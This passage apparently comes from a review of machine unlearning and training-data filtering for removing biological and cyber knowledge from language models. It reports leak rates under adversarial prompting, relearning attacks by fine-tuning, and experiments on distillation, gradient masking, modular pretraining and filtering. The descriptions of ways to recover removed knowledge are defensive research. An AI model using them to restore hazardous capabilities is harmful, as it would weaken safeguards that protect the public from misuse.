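| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

AltPO is a variant of NPO that also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. Without any unlearning, the model leaked in 87.5% of cases. SimNPO matched the untaught model almost perfectly on the standard score but reduced the leak rate by only about 13 percentage points.

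The direct requests were close to plain questions, with an instruction to answer from the training data. They produced leaks about as often as the average attack, so elaborate tricks do not explain most of this gap. Forget Quality compares patterns in the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. It evidently does little to predict whether the model will state the right answer when asked.

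The judge may also have counted too many responses as leaks. A person checked ten responses and found the judge's verdict right on seven. In one of the errors, the judge gave a score of 0.739 to an answer that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the biography made them a florist and a game developer. Because the attacking model revised failed prompts and tried again, a lenient judge had repeated chances to count a wrong answer as a leak.

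Some correct answers are also easy to guess. As an example of a leak, Gupta and colleagues give a response saying that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never read his biography might guess that from his name. It would be much less likely to guess that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, yet the AltPO model reproduced the sentence about the prize word for word.

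The study reports no leak rate for the same attack on a model that never saw the two biographies, although calculating Forget Quality already requires such a model. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% reflects retained knowledge and how much comes from guesses and the judge's mistakes. The word-for-word answers show that at least some of the knowledge survived. The study covers only 40 questions and one small model, and its facts came from fine-tuning, so the percentages may not carry over to knowledge of virology or hacking.

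Translation had much less effect. When the researchers asked the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one because it is based on word overlap with a reference answer, which may miss correct answers in other words or another script.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) sets the strictest standard for these tests, which is that no method should be able to recover what a model has truly unlearned. Its tests include prompts with other questions on the hazardous subject, which imitate a user who already knows part of it. The standard works only when the answer has to come from the model, so it fails if a tester can put the answer into the prompt, even in a form that nobody would recognize.

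Tests that use soft tokens can wrongly suggest that a model still holds deleted knowledge. Soft tokens are lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words. A computer adjusts the numbers until the model produces a text that the tester chose in advance. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that this technique can draw out any text, even random strings that were never in the training data. Even a model retrained from scratch without the deleted data would therefore fail such a test.

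## Methods that aim at deeper removal

Developers can attempt deeper removal before, during or after training. Acting later usually takes fewer resources and works on an existing model, but by then the knowledge has spread through the weights.

### Unlearning that resists relearning

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge so quickly. They recorded the activations that Llama-3.1-8B produces on a forget set and looked for the directions in which those activations vary most. A few dominant directions, which many texts share, account for most of the variation. The rest is spread across many minor directions that are more specific to individual texts.

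Existing unlearning methods mostly move the activations along the dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that movement. Changes along the minor directions last longer. A simplified mathematical model of training predicts the difference:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance × steps)

Here the variance measures how much the activations vary along a direction, the steps are relearning steps, and c is a constant. When relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% of the change along a direction with one hundredth of the variance.

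Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss. For RMU, the loss becomes

forget loss = average of ‖P(h_updated(t)) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

where P subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the dominant directions, and c and u are RMU's usual target size and random vector. Training then has little reason to change the dominant directions and puts its effort into the minor ones.

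Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
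| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking trains the model's neurons so that their output on hazardous text is unrelated to their original output. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the weight updates made during training.

MCU barely improved RMU, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement in the last two rows. With the full combination, biology accuracy after relearning was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and cybersecurity accuracy had recovered to about a fifth of its original margin above guessing. The MMLU score fell by less than a point. The method needs little extra computation, since the developer only has to find the dominant directions once. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and their formula implies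 that an attacker who fine-tunes for longer will recover more.

### Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to separate a model's behavior from the knowledge stored in its weights.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. When they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the deleted data can therefore leave hidden knowledge in the weights.

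The researchers also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the same English-only teacher. This student was about as slow to learn Korean as its teacher. It started with no knowledge of Korean and gained none from the teacher's outputs.

In practice a developer has no teacher that never learned the hazardous subject, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. If unlearning keeps the knowledge out of the teacher's outputs, the student has nothing to copy, even if the teacher's weights still hold it. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, RMU removed less of the targeted arithmetic than a rival method did and damaged more of the arithmetic it was supposed to keep, and the student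 trained from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting both α and β to 1 makes the student start from scratch. Larger values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

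Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. On WMDP, the team applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning, but MMLU performance fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the teacher first would add little expense for them.

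### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a removable part

Selective Gradient Masking reserves a small part of the network for a hazardous subject before training, so that the developer can delete it later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested the method by removing knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens.

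When the model trains on an article labeled as biology, only the reserved weights change. The computer calculates the usual correction for every weight, then sets the corrections for all the other weights to zero. For a sample of articles about other subjects, the developer switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The whole network trains normally on the remaining articles, which have no label. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

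Unlabeled articles may contain biology too, and the model could store what it learns from them in any of its parts. In practice most of it goes to the reserved part, which already specializes in the subject and so receives larger corrections. Shilov and colleagues measured how much ends up elsewhere. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

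The masked Wikipedia model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as a model that had trained on everything. An RMU model needed 50. A model trained without biology articles needed 325, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 350. Masking therefore gave about the same protection as the stricter filter while preserving more knowledge of neighboring subjects. It required the equivalent of 5% or 6% more computation. The models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the evidence only covers how well they predicted text and doesn't show whether they could help with dangerous work.

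GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added four small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model with 800 million weights. The modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each layer computes

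output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + … + m₄ × module₄(input)

where the core is the layer's main group of neurons and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run therefore gives 16 versions of the model. A developer could turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for the public.

Virology text always updates the virology module. In the main experiment, it also updated the shared weights about half the time. Updating the shared weights makes the model better at virology but separates the knowledge less cleanly. With a module turned off, the model was about as weak on that subject as a model trained without the data. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much compute.

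To compare methods, the researchers calculated how much ordinary training would produce the same prediction error as each method. A score of 0.60 means the model predicts text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Scores stay well above zero because general knowledge of language helps predict any text. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while data filtering scored 0.85 because it let the unlabeled hazardous texts through. When all the data had labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trained a core model on filtered data and then added a small set of weights for each subject.

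GRAM performed similarly to data filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removal became more effective as the models grew. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering, although the attack used only about half a million tokens per subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

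*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The method further trains the model to store hazardous knowledge in a few removable experts. It trains the other experts on general text without the removable ones, which is meant to make the hazardous knowledge they already hold decay. It freezes the parts of the network that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge there would presumably remain.

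### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data avoids having to find knowledge in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without texts related to biological threats.

A language model extracted telltale terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier can catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but then only 44% of the documents it flags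 are hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues also revised WMDP's biology test because they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

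The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU.

Filtering has had a smaller effect on hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training texts and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of finding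 and exploiting software flaws. A version trained with that data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cuts therefore took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents. Hacking depends heavily on the ability to read and write code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company also stated a modest aim, saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model scored below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%.

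### When the knowledge comes from elsewhere

A model that never learned a hazardous fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search tool could supply the same information. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defense in the study worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Shilov and colleagues expect their masked models to have the same weakness.

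A capable model may also infer information that was not in its training data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper and colleagues argue that removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will stop producing related content, because it can generalize from what remains. They add that unlearning cannot control what people do with a model's outputs. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues point out that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge for a harmful purpose. Removing all of that knowledge would damage the medical and security work that depends on it.

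The case for removal is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests and control the search tool, and safeguards that stop the model from misusing what it finds online should also stop it from misusing what it remembers. Removal may therefore be partly redundant for closed models, although an extra layer still helps when a safeguard fails. The developer of an open-weight model has little influence over its use beyond deciding what the weights contain.

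For those models, the case for removal is that it makes misuse more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect obtaining good data to be harder. Creating WMDP and its training sets cost over $200,000, and those are only proxies. An attacker who needs truly hazardous texts may have to find experts to write or select them. It is still unclear how much of this data an attacker would need.

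O'Brien and colleagues similarly answer the objection about search by arguing that if a model can easily look up a dangerous fact, so can its user, and the model adds little. This is persuasive for isolated facts, but less so when the user needs help understanding a technical paper or combining several. In that case, filtering would deter a novice only if the model also lacked the background to explain what it had found.

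A filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which can be an advantage when the model is closed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get expert help from the same filtered model that serves the public.
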